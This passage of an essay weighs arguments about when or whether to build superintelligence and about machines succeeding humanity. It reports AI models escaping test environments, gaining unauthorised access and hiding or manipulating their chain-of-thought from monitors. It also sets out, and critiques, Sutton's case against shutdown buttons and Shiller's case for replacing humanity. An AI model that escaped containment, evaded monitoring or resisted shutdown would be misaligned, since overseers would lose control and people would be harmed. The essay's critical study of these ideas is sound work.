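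The large cutoffs depend on the assumption that only superintelligence can lengthen lives. If narrower AI could double lifespans without any risk of extinction, the future without superintelligence would be worth 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.02), or about 438. Superintelligence would then add only faster growth, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29 percent to 4.3 percent. The objection about narrower systems therefore matters a great deal, even if they could achieve only part of this gain in lifespan.

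The result changes if Jones gives more weight to future generations. If lifespans stay the same, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy more of what counts. If lifespans double, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, partly because the model keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would consider extinction worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild, and would accept less risk than the table shows.

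The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. Economists put the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million, so lowering that person's risk of death by one percentage point is worth about $100,000, or two and a half years of average consumption. At that value, a fairly long delay could be worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses, and in the corrected code from August 2025, pausing is best under some assumptions.

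### Whether never building it would be a great loss

People who take the risk of superintelligence seriously may still not want to give it up forever. Alexander argued to Pinker in October 2026 that never building it would be a great loss. The two disagree sharply about the danger. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) expects each generation of models to be more intelligent than the last until they exceed people, while Pinker rejects the forecasts of doom that often follow from this. But Robbins notes that both favour regulation and neither wants a ban.

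Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In response to the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he remarks that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that could kill the patient, who will otherwise die soon of disease. Critics often compare it instead to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason.

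His simplest calculation counts only years of life. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

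The 97 percent comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. Most people would prefer to wait if waiting made the launch safer. In Bostrom's model, each person has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying during a year's delay, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 20 percent risk from AI to about 18 percent. People would do better to keep waiting as long as safety research made that much progress every year.

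Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a company has a system capable of superintelligence but before it deploys it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. So he suggests developing the technology quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, an approach he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This requires the company to control the system during testing and to be willing to wait while rivals catch up. If a system could escape during testing, much of the danger would come before the pause began.

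If medicine advanced enough without superintelligence, the best time to build superintelligence would be later. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that such advances will cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting fifty years for superintelligence could then make sense, since most people alive today would live to benefit from it. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause might drive the work into secret or military projects, turn into a permanent ban, or end with a sudden jump in AI ability because chips and algorithms had kept improving.

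Bostrom considers only people already alive, leaving out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but little if superintelligence arrived a century late. In earlier work he argued that even a very long delay could be right for their sake if it made extinction less likely. The great-loss argument is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a pause, which would leave most of the gains available.

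### Whether the careful should build it first

Altman warned about superintelligence before he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015. His blog post from that February, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill every human. In an interview reported by Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

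Some critics think AI executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Alexander replies that they gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, and Altman's post is a clear example. But if Altman's warning was sincere, it is harder to see why he went on to build the technology he had warned about. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit, he reasoned that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

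OpenAI's founders also wanted to spread the technology widely. Altman hoped that AI would empower individuals, and did not want "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", as Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes him. Alexander objected within days in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which compares the plan to sending every household instructions for a nuclear device that usually explodes if its builder makes a mistake. Sharing the technology prevents a monopoly, but it also makes an accident more likely if the machine is hard to build safely. OpenAI later stopped publishing its most capable models for anyone to copy.

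In 2021 a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company. Amodei reasons similarly about countries. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that China was several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that selling it chips during those years would give it "a giant boost" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay he doubts that humanity is mature enough for the power it is about to receive, and Quartz notes that he describes the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap.

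A careful company at the frontier of AI can develop safety methods that others copy, and governments may listen to it. But its presence can also make every company hurry. As an invented example, suppose a careless company working alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful rival joins and both rush, so the risk is 15 percent if the careful company wins and 30 percent if the careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 22.5 percent, so the careful company has made the world less safe even though it is half as dangerous as its competitor. Joining reduces the risk only if the careful company has a better than two-in-three chance of winning.

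Nobody knows the real figures, but the history gives the objection some support. OpenAI's founders set out to balance Google, some of their colleagues left to found Anthropic and be more careful than OpenAI, and all three companies now compete to build the strongest models. In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement that accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. But once a race is under way, a company that leaves may not slow it down. That makes the case for staying in stronger than the case for joining was, particularly if the company uses its position to get the others to slow down too.

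### Whether defence requires stronger systems

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and he believes people have only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical systems. Later, someone might train a very capable agent to do harm, and it might go further than that person intended. Other agents might pursue their own aims by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. AI may also help people engineer new pathogens. Pachocki expects that only powerful AI will be able to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

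In computer security, a defender with a better model than the attacker's can find and repair a flaw before the attacker finds it. If hospitals and power companies can use each new model six months before attackers have anything similar, they keep that lead however fast the technology develops. Slower development would even help them, since installing repairs takes time. The argument therefore supports giving defenders early access to new models, but it supports racing ahead only if some attacker would refuse to slow down and would otherwise overtake them.

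The defending AI also has to be trustworthy. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training. A model that generalises from its training in this way could threaten the systems it is supposed to protect.

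OpenAI checks for such behaviour mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish the content of this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

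He therefore concludes that no company can responsibly keep expanding its models "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the meantime he wants AI to do more of the safety research. Altman called the essay important, but Constantin pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only three days before the essay appeared.

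Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that he does not think researchers as a group should greatly accelerate. These views are compatible, since a company that slows down alone may lose its influence without much reducing the danger. But in that case competition keeps OpenAI moving so fast, and the need for defence is at most part of the reason.

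### Risk without consent

On 8 September 2026, two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

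In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. His resignation is therefore evidence of the pressure on Anthropic, not of misconduct there. He left after four months at the company, two months before he would have received any of its shares, so his warning is hard to dismiss as marketing.

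The next day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's argument that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

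Bostrom's comparison with surgery helps to explain the complaint. A surgeon who operates on a patient without permission does wrong, even if the operation is a good bet. Here there are billions of patients, and their interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people would do better to wait.

In Jones's formula, the risk a person should accept in return for faster growth depends on how much they already consume. With a γ of 2 and no change in lifespan, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 10 percent, while someone who consumes four times the average should accept only up to 1.2 percent. The people who run AI companies are mostly very rich, so by this measure they should be among the most cautious. But they would also gain profit, influence and a place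 in history, and most of the people they put at risk would not.

Supporters can reply that nobody consents to dying of cancer either, and that a ban would cause deaths too, among people who might have wanted to take the chance. Governments also allow cars and power stations without everyone's agreement. Voters can change those policies if they turn out badly, but nobody could reverse an extinction. The lack of consent does not show that building superintelligence is always wrong, but it is a reason to leave the decision to public institutions instead of companies. One country's government may not be enough, since a system that escaped control in California would also endanger people in Kenya, who have no vote in the United States.

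## Machines as humanity's children or the next stage of evolution

Some AI researchers accept or look forward to machines taking over from humans, either because they see machines as the next stage of evolution or because they see them as humanity's children. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* reports that Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told *The Wall Street Journal* that few people in the field think humans should get out of the way, but that those few hold very influential positions.

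### The evolutionary argument

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out the evolutionary argument in the 1980s. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) predicted that machines would equal humans within forty years, or by 2028. He borrowed an idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first living things were clay crystals, and that DNA began as a useful addition to them and then took over. Moravec expected machines to take over from DNA-based life in a similar way.

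Genes once carried nearly all the information an organism needed. People also rely on culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people to maintain it and pass it on, but machines do more of this work every year. Once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people. At that point, Moravec wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He expected evolution to go much faster from then on. A year later, in *After Life*, he explained that this was because machines would design their successors on purpose.

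In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) also thought that robots were repeating the history of animals. He compared factory machines without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. He expected robots with the senses and movement of reptiles within the decade, and robots that learn like mammals in the following half century. He called this parallel loose, and it has held less well than he hoped, since computers learned to write essays and prove theorems before any robot could look after itself in a wood as a squirrel does.

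Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped invent a type of neural network that phones used for years to recognise speech, has compared the arrival of intelligent machines to the origin of life. He tells audiences to think of humanity as a stepping stone towards greater complexity, and to be content with that. He expects machines to spread through the galaxy, because most matter and energy is in space, and to be interested mainly in one another. In a 2017 interview with *The Guardian*, he said they would pay about as much attention to people as people do to ants. He meant this to be reassuring, but machines could harm people without paying attention to them, just as builders destroy ants' nests.

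In the interview with Patel in which he called succession inevitable, Richard Sutton divided the history of the universe into four stages: dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life now produces designed beings. Sutton contrasts designed beings with replicators, such as plants, animals and people, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can make an intelligent child, but they cannot explain its intelligence or redesign it. Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design, and those minds to design others. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about this last stage.

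These versions differ in detail but share an argument:

1. Complexity and intelligence have repeatedly passed to new and more capable carriers.
2. Machines will be more capable carriers of intelligence than people.
3. So intelligence will pass from people to machines.
4. People should welcome the next stage of this process, or at least not resist it.
5. So people should welcome succession, or at least not resist it.

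Steps 1 to 3 are a forecast, and a person could accept them with dread. The argument for welcoming succession depends on step 4.

### Larry Page, Elon Musk and the bootloader

The best-known dispute about step 4 took place at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark describes it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Larry Page, a founder of Google, argued that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page thought that life would have to be digital to spread through the galaxy, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be so sure that these minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone who treats life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon instead of carbon.

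In a December 2026 interview, Musk again gave his break with Page as his reason for helping to found OpenAI, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). Page's side is known mainly through Musk and Tegmark, whose institute had received $10 million from Musk, so Page's view may have been subtler than they suggest. But if their accounts are right, the accusation missed Musk's point, because a person could value silicon minds as much as human ones and still want to know what those minds would do to everyone else.

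Musk's position has become harder to distinguish from Page's. In 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more likely. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes this post alongside one from April 2025 in which Musk makes the same prediction without "hope" or "unfortunately". On 5 October 2026 he posted about spreading superintelligence to the stars. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the October post as recasting an old warning as a success, though Musk still talks about the risks.

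Torres reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Dean Ball of OpenAI were among the readers who took this as support for replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz had come to a similar view earlier that year, writing in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

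Two months after the post, Musk said in a podcast for the magazine *Tablet* that he was on "Team Human", and declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader. According to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he argued that civilisation should keep humans as a safety net, because they have survived on Earth for a very long time and nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable. For the same reason, he wants people to have more children and settle other planets. He also expects machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence by a factor of millions, which would make humanity something like a tribe of chimpanzees by comparison.

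Musk says he hopes that superintelligence will protect people, so Marcus's reading is probably too strong. But humans are useful as a backup only while the machines might fail. If machines ran for a few centuries without trouble, Musk would need another reason for keeping humans.

### Whether evolution leads anywhere

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in a particular place, and that is often something simpler, so Darwin's theory does not describe a ladder with intelligence at the top. Tapeworms have lost their gut because they live in the guts of other animals, and some cave fish have lost their eyes. If success is measured by numbers or total mass, bacteria are far ahead of people. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon, more than a thousand times the roughly 0.06 billion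 tonnes in humans.

The most complex living things today are more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how this could happen without any tendency towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be. Random changes could not make it much simpler, but they could make it more complex, so the most complex species became more complex over time while most life stayed bacterial. Other biologists think that competition does favour larger brains in some groups of animals. Even if they are right, the tendency is limited to a few branches of life, one of which happens to include humans.

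Sutton's four stages also don't support the conclusion that designed beings will replace people. Stars did not use up all the dust, and they still shine now that there are planets. Life still depends on a planet and a star. Each stage added something new without removing the old, which suggests, if anything, that designed beings would exist alongside living ones. Moravec's comparison with clay and DNA is a better precedent for replacement, because in it DNA displaces clay as the carrier of information, but chemists have never confirmed that life began in clay.

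The cosmic story also covers only three transitions, which people chose in hindsight. A different choice of stages could make the story end with another form of life, such as beetles.

Today's AI also probably doesn't belong in Sutton's last stage. Companies can copy a language model without understanding how it thinks, so by his definition it is more like a replicator than a designed being.

Effective accelerationists have tried to derive the missing direction from physics. Their movement, known as e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 and wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) argues that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should follow this "will of the universe". It says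 e/acc has no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

Its authors draw on work by the physicist Jeremy England, who studied how matter organises itself when something keeps supplying it with energy. England starts from a known result about systems surrounded by air or water at a steady temperature T:

(probability of a change) / (probability of its exact reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

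If a change releases heat equal to ten times kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings, it is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. Matter that absorbs energy and gives it off as heat can therefore move into an arrangement that it is very unlikely to leave. England has suggested that this helps to explain how lifelike structures form.

The formula compares a change only with its own reverse. It does not predict which of many possible changes will happen, and it has no term for intelligence. A forest fire, which involves no intelligence, also releases a great deal of heat and is hard to undo. A human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram and an ordinary hairdryer about 3,000, so ranking things by how fast they turn energy into heat would put the hairdryer far ahead. Effective accelerationists would answer that they value civilisations that grow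 and think, not heat. That view is more attractive, but it places the value in growth and thought, and the thermodynamics adds nothing to it.

### From what will happen to what is good

Even if evolution did lead to machines, it would not follow that people should welcome them. The smallpox virus also evolved and spread successfully for many centuries, and people were right to wipe it out. Philosophers usually trace this objection to David Hume, who noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be. Step 4 of the evolutionary argument makes the same move unless something else supports it.

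Moravec called Darwinian evolution a process that "learns from the past but is blind to the future", and thought that people had gained enough foresight to choose goals and guide it a little. He recommended guiding it towards beings with even more foresight. But if people can guide evolution, they can also choose a different direction, and evolution gives them no basis for that choice.

Sutton asks people to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". The universe has no literal point of view, but the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick used the same phrase for impartiality, the idea that one person's good matters no more than another's. An impartial judge would not favour humans just for being human, but would have to count the interests of the more than eight billion people already alive, most of whom would rather not be replaced.

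Sutton has since made the missing step more explicit. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that there is nothing sacred about humanity, and that it would be all right for people to go if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. His argument now relies on comparing a universe with people in charge to one without them, rather than on evolution. That comparison might favour the machines if, for instance, they had better lives.

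### The offspring argument

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." He begins with the limits of human bodies and minds, citing an estimate that people can learn and later recall only about two bits of information a second. At that rate, everything a person learned in twelve hours a day for a hundred years would fit on a compact disc. He expected people to overcome such limits by replacing worn-out organs and then parts of the brain until nothing biological was left. He saw no sense in asking whether machines would replace "us", and adopted Moravec's term "mind-children" for them.

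Minsky moves here between people merging with machines and engineers building machines from scratch. A person who replaces their brain piece by piece might or might not remain the same person, but either way this is merger. The word "children" is needed only for the machine built from scratch, which was never a person. The same ambiguity appears in Silicon Valley today. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports that a dinner party host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on being the last generation that would have to think about reproducing biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. Uploading would be more a way of not dying than a way of having children.

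In an interview for Wired's *Superhumanism* (1995), Moravec said that people could build robot children, new beings suited to new conditions, and that in the long run these were more likely to resurrect their makers than biological children were. He thought biological reproduction wasteful because it passes on genes but loses most of what a person has learned, which robots could also inherit.

At a conference in Toronto in 2023, Sutton suggested celebrating AI's achievements as extensions of human civilisation, according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. Two years later, Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a choice.

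The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When people's descendants do well, this is partly a success for the people themselves.
2. What makes someone a descendant, in the sense that matters, is inheriting culture and not genes.
3. Machines will inherit human culture.
4. So the success of machines will partly be humanity's success.
5. So people should not regard succession as a defeat.

Premise 2 is more plausible than it may look. Adoptive parents are as proud of their children as other parents are, and teachers take pride in their pupils. Premise 3 has become stronger since Moravec wrote. He imagined robots that would learn culture by working alongside people, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

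### Danaher's artificial offspring

The philosopher John Danaher makes the most careful case for machine descendants in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, which starts from two thought experiments by Samuel Scheffler. In one, you will live a normal life, but you know that a disaster will kill everyone else thirty days after your death. In the other, nobody dies early, but all humans have become infertile, so the people now alive are the last. Scheffler thinks that most people would despair in both cases and would see much less point in writing novels or looking for a cure for cancer. Since nobody in the infertility case loses a child or a friend early, people's lives seem to get some of their meaning from expecting that others, including strangers, will come after them.

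Danaher then makes three further claims:

- People have reason to pursue projects that make it more likely that someone will carry on after them.
- The successors do not have to be biologically human. They have to share something like human values and interests, and carry on human projects.
- Robots of this kind could do so more reliably than people. They could survive long journeys through space without food or oxygen, and would not get human diseases.

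He concludes that people have reason to try to create such robots. He adds that nobody would have to go through pregnancy to produce them, and that they might detect damage without feeling pain.

Danaher also repeats the disaster thought experiment in a version where the next generation will consist entirely of robots who share our hopes, and something will destroy them all thirty days after your death. He thinks this would be about as upsetting as the original. Perhaps it would, but that shows only that people would care about losing such robots. Changing the infertility case so that no more babies are born but robots carry on would better test whether robots can take the place of people. Many people would find this less bleak than an empty planet but still think something terrible had happened.

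Danaher would let people go on having babies while the robots were being developed. He claims only that there is a reason to develop them, and that other reasons, such as the danger from machines smarter than people, might outweigh it.

Danaher also says in a footnote that the robots must not be drastically different from humans. Their abilities should be within the human range or slightly above it, because otherwise they might stop caring about human projects. This makes his paper poor support for the succession that Sutton and Moravec expect, because he excludes the machines most likely to take control, those with abilities far beyond the human range.

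### How machines differ from children

Human parents can leave much to biology. Babies want company and dislike pain without being taught, and almost every child grows up able to feel sorry for someone. Even parents who do a poor job usually raise a recognisable human being. The designers of a machine don't have this help from biology. A language model learns an enormous amount about human values from its training text, but it can do so without adopting them, just as a historian can understand Aztec sacrifice without wanting to practise it. Whether a machine holds the values it can describe depends on the rest of its training, and the companies admit that this training does not yet work reliably.

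Children also spend many years among adults who are stronger and more experienced. Parents can notice a cruel streak in a six-year-old and try to correct it. Minsky imagined mind-children who think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem to them about as long as a year. For such a child, an hour's talk with a parent would last more than a century. It is hard to see how anyone could raise it, except by getting its values right before switching it on.

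Machines could also join society much faster than children do. About 130 million babies are born each year, which is about 1.6 percent of the population of 8.3 billion. They are always heavily outnumbered by people born earlier, and they live under existing customs for decades before they run anything. A company that has trained one capable AI system can start a million copies within days if it has the chips, and any fault in the system will be in every copy.

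Ordinary parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and having an heir makes this easier to bear. If machines brought about human extinction, humanity would die because of its heirs. Humanity also already has about two billion children under fifteen who expect to inherit the world, and calling machines their siblings would not make up for losing it.

These differences matter most if machines replace people. A slow succession in which people lived on comfortably and had time to teach the machines would be more like a family business passing to the next generation. Even then, the comparison would hold only if the machines behaved like a family's next generation, and calling them children does not make them behave that way.

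Sutton uses the comparison with children to argue against controlling AI. He asked *The Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not, but they do want to be able to stop a toddler from hitting the baby, and they want police and courts to exist when the toddler grows up. His comparison also depends on switching off a machine being like killing a child, which would be true only if the machine had similar moral worth.

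At the Toronto conference he made a better comparison, between AI systems and fellow citizens. People have different goals and mostly live together in peace, so perhaps some AI systems could do the same without perfect alignment. (He did not want self-driving cars to have this freedom.) But people live in peace partly because no one person can overpower all the others, and a superintelligence might be able to. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who spoke at the same event, answered that smarter beings have virtually never exterminated less smart ones. That claim is hard to accept, since humans killed off the great auk and, very probably, many other animals. Sutton and Agüera y Arcas agreed that the aim should be to avoid domination altogether.

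### Patel's objection

Patel accepted for the sake of argument that machines could count as part of humanity, but said this would not settle much, because the Nazis were human too. If people learned that the next generation would be Nazis, they would rightly be very worried about handing over power to them.

The objection works because it applies even if the machines are humanity's children. A son who becomes a murderer is still his parents' son. So even if every premise about inheritance is true, people still need to know what the machines would do with their power, and they cannot learn that from the machines' descent.

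Sutton replied that people should work on goals closer to home, such as their own families. He called it rather aggressive to insist that the whole future go one's own way, because other people want a different future and conflict would result. Patel again drew a comparison with raising children, saying that good parents try to make a daughter honest and decent in case she ends up running a company, without planning for her to run a particular one. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but pointed out that people educate their children anyway, and said that an AI that was honest and refused to do serious harm would be a reasonable aim even without a complete theory of morality.

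Sutton said at this point that any change should be voluntary. The principle is good, but succession is difficult to make voluntary. One person can let a machine manage their money without affecting the neighbours much, but if a country hands its government and army to machines, those who voted against it live under the machines too. The Amish in the United States have been able to refuse cars and mains electricity for a century, but only because the much more powerful society around them allows it.

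People who refused succession would be in the same position, with machines as the powerful society. Their refusal would have an effect only if the machines respected it, even when doing so was inconvenient for them. So Sutton's principle requires machines that reliably care about what people have and have not agreed to, which is one of the values Patel wanted to teach them.

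## The moral argument for replacing humanity

Patel wanted to know what machines would do with power before anyone gave it to them. Some philosophers think people would have a moral reason to let machines replace humanity if they could be sure the machines would be kind, wise and much happier than any human. That reason would not depend on whether machines are the next stage of evolution.

### Shiller's argument

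The clearest statement of this view comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. Designers will be able to leave out most human failings, so these beings could have much better lives than people do.
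3. When people can make future generations much better off at little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would produce more welfare if they went to artificial beings.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, people should arrange for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them.

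Shiller assumes premises 1 and 2 and supports them only briefly. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not happiness. People age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and are cruel to one another. A designer would have no reason to copy any of this.

Shiller defends premise 3 by comparing it with a principle few people would give up: it is wrong to gain a little when later generations lose far more. Suppose a policy lets people burn as much coal as they like, and their descendants two centuries later live on a much hotter planet. The policy also changes where people live and whom they marry, so after two centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed under a more cautious policy. As long as their lives are worth living, none of them can complain that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy is wrong.

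If a choice about future people is wrong even though it harms nobody in particular, the reason seems to be that it leads to a worse-off population instead of a better-off one. Shiller argues that the same reasoning supports choosing a much better-off population when one is available. Someone might object that failing to improve the future is less bad than making it worse, but that distinction requires a normal future for comparison, and here the future depends on the choice itself. Shiller adds that if only harms counted, people could hardly justify any large policy, since almost all do some harm in the long run.

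Another explanation of why burning the coal is wrong is that people owe decent conditions to whoever comes after them. They may owe this without owing it to anyone to create the happiest possible successors. Similarly, parents must feed the children they have, but few people think a couple does wrong by having an ordinary child when a child from a donated embryo would probably have been happier. Shiller's argument is strongest for those who already accept the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose the child with the best expected life.

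Shiller imagines people having fewer children, or none, over several generations. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and people would keep the right to have children if they wanted them. Shiller says this would be the good and decent thing for the species to do, but does not say that anyone has a duty to go along with it.

Premise 3 applies only if living people would lose little. Scheffler's infertility case, in which the last generation despairs even though nobody dies early, suggests that they could lose a lot. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. That probably wouldn't comfort people who had wanted grandchildren, though it might comfort those who already thought of machines as family.

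Shiller also replies to three objections. If struggle and imperfection make life meaningful, designers can build them into machines' lives, and evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of hardships such as cancer. If medicine could perfect people instead, they would still need far more food and land than machines. And if the world would be poorer without human beings, a few small human communities would be enough to preserve that diversity.

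### Ten billion humans or ten billion machines

Suppose that everyone now alive will live out their life in comfort and must decide who will live after them. One possible future contains ten billion humans with a welfare of 5 each, and another contains ten billion artificial beings with a welfare of 9 each. On this scale, a life at 0 is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

On the total view, the best future is the one with the largest sum of welfare. The humans' welfare adds up to 50 billion and the artificial beings' to 90 billion, so the total view favours replacement.

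Some philosophers count only the welfare of people who will exist whatever anyone decides. That excludes both future humans and the machines that would replace them, so the two futures are equally good on this view unless the decision affects people alive today. If eight billion people each lose 0.5 units of welfare because they know humanity is ending, replacement is worse by 4 billion units, however happy the machines would be. But if people alive today were better off overall because they enjoyed life without childcare, the same view would favour replacement.

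A third view adds some value, H, if humanity continues. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word means, discusses a defence of this idea by the philosopher Johann Frick. Frick points out that people can cherish something and want it to last without wanting more of it, as they do with the Great Sphinx of Giza. Because humans die, preserving humanity requires new people, but not as many as possible. On this view, the human future is better than the artificial one if H is more than 40 billion, equal to the welfare of eight billion human lives.

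The ranking changes again if people can choose a mixture:

| | Ten billion humans | Ten billion artificial beings | 10 million humans and 9.99 billion artificial beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 50 billion | 90 billion | 89.96 billion |
| Effect on people alive today, if each loses 0.5 when humanity ends | 0 | −4 billion | 0 |
| Total welfare plus H if humanity continues | 50 billion + H | 90 billion | 89.96 billion + H |

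The mixture is better than the all-human future whatever the value of H, and better than full replacement once H exceeds 0.04 billion, a thousandth of the value at which the all-human future became better than full replacement. So giving weight to humanity's survival is a good reason to prevent extinction, but not to maintain a population of billions. Anyone who wants billions of humans must also value something else, such as people having as many children as they like or humans staying in charge.

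Shiller's reply about diversity also changes what the original argument supports. If keeping a few communities of humans would sacrifice so little, even a small reason to keep them is enough, and the argument supports a world that belongs almost entirely to machines rather than human extinction.

### Dying out and being gone

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts such views by asking what would be bad about the end of humanity. Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about whether the resulting state would be bad.

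Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On such a view, if a superintelligence used sound arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity died out over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a view of this kind, with some qualifications, and still thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew that the world was ending might suffer a despair that no ordinary disaster causes.

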